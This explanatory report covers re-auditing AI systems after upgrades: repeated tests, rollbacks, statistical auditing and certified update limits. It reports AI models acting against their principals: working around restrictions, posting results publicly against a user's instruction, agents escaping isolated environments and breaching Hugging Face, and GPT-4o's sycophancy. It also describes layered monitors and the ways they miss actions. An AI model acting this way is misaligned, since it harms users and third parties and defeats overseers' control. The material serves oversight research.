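Publishing the full record of the review would be unsafe. A full description of a weakness in a developer's monitoring could help an attacker or end up in a future model's training data. Transcripts may also contain customers' private information, and details of training methods would help competitors.

A developer may have good reasons to withhold sensitive details, but it can also use those reasons to hide an embarrassing result. It can usually report that a monitor failed, how often, and whether the fault remains, without publishing the method that defeated it. If even the failure rate is too sensitive, the developer can say that it has removed a result and explain how the omission affects the conclusion.

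A developer can show auditors more than it shows the public without letting them keep copies of everything. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving different auditors different levels of access, setting time limits, and using secure rooms where people can examine material but not copy it. A developer could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report on the day it releases the redacted one. A regulator that later requested the full report could then confirm that nobody had changed it since.

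Disclosure deadlines help too, although OpenAI's voluntary ones probably wouldn't cover an incident as serious as the Hugging Face attack. Under a process it announced in September 2026, the company aims to disclose straightforward incidents within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases can take longer, especially if they involve other organisations.

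## Repeating the checks after the upgrade

A good record of the first review gives developers a baseline once the new model is in use. They need one because the first review relied on the old model's conversations, invented scenarios and guesses about how people would use the new abilities. After a few weeks, real sessions with the new model can replace some of the guesses.

The system may also have changed since the review, even if nobody has updated it. *Evaluate*, part of an Australian government standard for AI systems, warns that a system that learns as it runs can change its behaviour without a new version or a formal test. An agent with persistent memory can change in a similar way, because each note it saves can affect later sessions.

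### The second round, step by step

1. Rerun the earlier tests without changing them.
2. Add tests for the new abilities and for faults that have come to light since.
3. Compare the results with the predictions from the first review.
4. Inspect the memories and logs that the new model has produced.
5. Widen access only if the results hold.

The small firm installed its new accounts assistant for letters and invoices only, and that decision lapses on 1 June. In May the manager therefore repeats the password test from the hazard entry with the same scenario, instructions, tools, grader and number of runs. If the manager switched to a stricter grader, a rise from 9 logins in 300 runs to 20 could come from the grader or from the assistant. Running the old model again is a useful control, because if its result also differs from before, something in the test set-up has probably changed.

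Unchanged tests get less informative with age. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks fixed tests across generations of models to spot known faults that return. It adds that a newer model may easily recognise a test environment that looked realistic to an older one. Developers may also have trained the model on similar tasks, improving its results on the test but not its behaviour elsewhere. An old test also can't cover an ability that the old system lacked, such as sending email.

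New tests fill these gaps but have no earlier results to compare with. Running them on the old model as well provides a baseline, at least for tasks it can attempt. OpenAI looks for new faults with auditing agents that may alter tasks and environments until something goes wrong. When an audit exposes a gap in the fixed tests, staff confirm the finding and build a new fixed test from it. This is a good arrangement because the next round's fixed tests then cover the faults found in this one.

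OpenAI also compared test results with real use. Unexpectedly, models that reasoned a lot about what they were supposed to do in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models even though the rates did not match. But in peralice's small experiment, one line about a benchmark doubled the apparent improvement, which is a reason not to rely on such comparisons for every fault.

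In the third step, reviewers compare the predicted rates with the realised ones, having decided beforehand how large a gap will need an explanation. A rate far below the prediction also deserves attention, because the monitor may have stopped working or a safeguard may be blocking actions before anyone can see what the model would have done. OpenAI acknowledges this second limit in its own monitoring.

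New memories need the same inspection as the old ones, partly because the new model may have written things its predecessor never would. An unreleased OpenAI model, for example, inserted instructions into its own context summaries. The logs can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used reasoning models to look for such faults in how users respond. A reply such as "I told you not to touch that folder" can point the reviewer to a possible fault.

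The firm should then expand the assistant's access in small steps. If it gave the assistant permission to change bank details and to send email on the same day, a later fault would be harder to trace to either permission. OpenAI took a similar approach when it restarted work after the Hugging Face attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company assessed workloads one by one before letting them resume, and ran smaller training and tests before its largest planned run.

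OpenAI requires a review before each new stage of access, but this may be too infrequent for an agent that works for days. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, says that a long task can create new risks as it proceeds. He thinks developers should reassess the model's abilities and tools after each change and decide again whether to let it continue.

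### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. It also endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means pleasing users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to reduce the problem, and on 28 April began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

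*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published that May, explains what had gone wrong. The new version had done well in automated tests, and users seemed to like it in a small trial that gave some people the new version and others the old one. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had no figure to weigh against the good results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

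The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A larger trial would only have given OpenAI more confidence in the wrong answer, because the trial measured what people enjoyed, and people enjoy flattery. Sheahan's method has a similar weakness here, since a user who is pleased with bad advice gives no sign that anything is wrong.

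OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even without quantitative evidence. It also planned an early trial for users willing to give feedback. The blocking rule may matter most, because the new tests will catch sycophancy if it returns, but testers' unease is often the only early sign of a fault that has no test yet.

Later measurements suggest that sycophancy became less common but did not disappear. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the main chat model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). Early measurements of real conversations also showed that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

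*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models still endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In the experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. Developers who train or select models on user approval therefore have a reason to test for sycophancy after every update.

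### A long-running model withdrawn and restored

OpenAI withdrew a different model before the public had used it. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model sometimes worked around restrictions to finish a task. Earlier models that ran into the same restrictions had usually stopped and returned to the user.

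The company's existing tests had not captured this. In some cases each action looked acceptable alone and only the sequence was a problem, so checks that approved one action at a time were of little use. OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, after finding that its models got worse at this as a task went on.
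- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a session and can pause it.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI restored limited internal access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. It also found that better results on the incident-based tests went along with safer behaviour in real use, which is good evidence that such tests are worth building.

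The replay is weaker evidence. OpenAI gives no counts, and it notes that the model did not always repeat the unwanted action, because of chance and imperfect reconstruction. Runs in which the model behaves well don't test whether the monitor would catch misbehaviour, so the useful figure is the share caught among runs that did go wrong. The severity ratings are also debatable. One command that the monitor missed would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. The outcome was minor because the command timed out, but another attempt might not.

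"No serious attempts seen" also depends on how well the company was looking. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of that breach, which occurred in a separate test the same month, until about a week after it happened.

### Testing monitors on a recorded incident

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and tested it on the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system. Probes monitor the model's internal activity, a reviewer model examines its reasoning and tool use, and an investigative agent can read the full transcript to decide whether a person needs to step in. According to Business Today, the system in the test alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment. In the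 real incident, the agents broke into Hugging Face more than 30 hours after that point.

OpenAI believes the warning would have given its staff time to intervene, but that depends on what they do with it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alert in June, and the evaluation continued. Under rules that Help Net Security described in August, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If the alert had taken 30 minutes to arrive and the decision another 30, staff would still have had more than a day left. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend alerts that pause the affected run automatically, which would remove most of the 30 minutes allowed for the decision.

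Catching a known incident does not show that the monitors would catch a new one. The people who improved the monitors knew what had happened in July and had strong reason to make sure the new versions would catch it. Their changes may depend on features of that incident that the next one will lack. The agents in a recording also can't react to the new monitors, whereas agents at work might notice them and behave differently.

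Even if the July incident had been a random sample of future ones, a single success would prove very little. If a monitor catches all of n independent incidents, the lowest detection rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

lowest rate = 0.05^(1/n)

| Incidents, all caught | Lowest detection rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |

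The September case in which a model in training reached the internet is better evidence, because it happened live. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. But both incidents involved getting out of an isolated environment, so this success is only weak evidence that the system would catch slower or quieter misbehaviour, such as subtly altering research results. We also can't tell from it how many incidents the system missed.

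Developers can get closer to an answer by withholding some incidents from the people who build the monitors and using them only for the final test. They can also ask a separate team to invent attacks. OpenAI uses simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic and deliberate attempts to defeat the system. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the company says it will keep testing its monitors against new forms of misalignment. Developers would learn more from attacks that the monitors' designers had never seen than from replaying the events of July again.

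### What a rollback does not restore

If the second round of checks goes badly, developers can restore the old model. This mostly worked for GPT-4o, because the update had changed how a chatbot talked. But restoring an agent's old weights doesn't undo the changes it has already made outside itself.

Suppose the small firm goes back to its old assistant after two months. The memory now contains notes by the newer model, which the old one may misread. The newer model has also reorganised the invoice folders and sent letters to suppliers. If the firm gave the newer model permission to send email, the old model now has that permission too, although nobody has tested it with email access. Reviewers therefore need to treat a rollback like any other change to the system and check how the old model works with the current memory, files and permissions.

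Some outside actions can't be undone. OpenAI's long-running model posted its results to a public project after its user had told it to share them only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by another company's model. This did little harm because the method was a useful way to train a small language model. Closing the post would have been just as ineffective if it had contained customers' files.

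Before an upgrade, the developer therefore needs to save:

- the old weights and their digital fingerprint, or the exact version name if another company hosts the model, with an assurance that the version will stay available
- the standing instructions, scaffolding, settings and monitoring rules
- the memory store, documents and search index, with the embedding model that built the index
- a dated copy of every file and database that the agent can change
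- a list of permissions and accounts, so that staff can withdraw anything added later
- the tests, graders and earlier results, to check the restored system
- written instructions for the rollback, with the name of the person who can order it

From the moment of the upgrade, the developer also needs a log of every change the agent makes, every message or payment it sends, and everything it publishes. If staff had only a backup, they would have to either keep all the agent's work or lose two months of everyone's. The log lets them reverse the agent's changes without undoing other people's, and see which suppliers to contact about an incorrect letter.

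When the firm restores the old state, it should replace any passwords the newer model may have seen. It should also practise the whole rollback on a copy, since a backup that nobody has ever restored may turn out to be incomplete when the firm needs it.

### False alarms from repeated checks

Developers who check often will sometimes see an alarm when nothing is wrong. Suppose a weekly test has a 5% chance of flagging a sound model. Over 20 independent checks:

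chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Over a year of weekly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 93%. A developer that rolled back at every alarm would very likely withdraw a sound model within the year. More likely, staff would start to ignore the alarms, including any real one.

A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of checks. With 20 checks, each would use a threshold of 0.25%, and the overall chance of a false alarm would stay just under 5%. But the developer has to know the number of checks in advance, and the checks miss more real faults when the threshold is stricter.

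Adding new results to a growing total and testing the total each time causes a related problem. The checks then overlap, so the 64% no longer applies, but the chance of a false alarm still keeps rising. As Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out, someone who watches an ordinary p-value continuously and stops when it looks bad enough will eventually reject even a sound model. (A p-value is the chance of seeing results at least this bad if the model is sound.)

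Zhou and colleagues use methods that stay valid whenever the tester decides to stop. They treat the audit as a series of bets against the model. The tester starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every run:

new score = old score × (probability of the result if the model is worse than the standard ÷ probability if it just meets the standard)

Suppose the firm wants its assistant to stop and ask in at least 95% of blocked requests, and bets that the true figure is 80%. The score starts at 1. Each good run multiplies it by 0.80 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.84, and each failure multiplies it by 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4. For a model that just meets the standard, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 4 = 1, so the firm can't expect to gain by betting against it. The firm sets the alarm at 20 because, by Ville's inequality, a model that meets the standard has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching that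 score, however often anyone looks.

| Week | Failures in 10 runs | Score at the end of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 66 |

No single week is conclusive, but the accumulated evidence raises the alarm in the third week. The manager did not have to plan for 30 runs, and could have chosen harder requests for the following week after seeing the first failures, as long as the standard was meant to hold for those requests too. Reviewers already do this when they follow up something suspicious, but ordinary statistical tests don't account for it. Zhou and colleagues report that their methods can sometimes reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations.

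The 5% limit applies only to false alarms. A low score means that the tester has not found enough evidence against the model, not that the model is sound. Zhou and colleagues therefore run a second test alongside the first. It assumes that the tester's search will settle, within a set budget, on a group of inputs where the model falls below the standard. If the results contradict that assumption, the model passes this particular audit.

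The conclusion extends to the whole model only if the search has a large enough budget and would eventually find a failing group whenever one exists. Even then, it covers only groups above a minimum size. If that minimum were 1% of all inputs, a failure confined to one session in 100,000 could go undetected. Better statistics do not improve a weak search, and Zhou and colleagues warn against basing broad claims of safety on a weak audit.

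### Formal limits on updates

Repeated checks find bad updates after they happen. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a method intended to prevent some of them. The method calculates a region around the model's current weights where the model provably keeps a chosen property, then confines all further training to that region.

Let θ′ be any set of weights in the region T, and let φ measure how badly the model does on the property. The guarantee is:

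for every θ′ in T, average φ(θ′) ≤ δ

In the experiments, φ was one minus the accuracy on an earlier task. With δ = 0.05, every permitted update would keep at least 95% accuracy on that task.

Suppose a model has a single weight, set to 2.0, and the certified region runs from 1.7 to 2.4. If further training would move the weight to 2.9, the method moves it back to 2.4, the nearest permitted value. If an additional task has a certified region from 1.9 to 2.6, only values from 1.9 to 2.4 keep both guarantees. Real models have too many weights to find the largest safe region exactly, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for simpler shapes, such as a high-dimensional box, that they can prove to be safe.

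The guarantee is unusually strong because it holds whatever data or training method produced the update. Even poisoned training data could not push the model's average accuracy on the old task below the limit. But poisoned data might still plant a backdoor, because a trigger that never appears in the old task's data has no effect on that average. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the model will learn anything new, since a region that contains only the current weights satisfies it but allows no update.

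The calculation also must estimate the average from a limited sample, which leaves a small probability of error that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues can bound. Because the region surrounds the existing weights, the method suits training a model further but not replacing it with a newly pretrained one. It does not protect against bad memories or unwise permissions.

The experiments tested the method on synthetic data, two standard sets of small images (MNIST and CIFAR-10), hate-speech classification and adapting language models to other languages. The method matched or beat ordinary techniques for keeping a model from forgetting earlier tasks. These settings are much simpler than that of an agent that works for hours with a company's files. To use the method for such an agent, a developer would first need a measurable property that captured something like "does not work around restrictions",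 and a representative sample of the situations in which it should hold.
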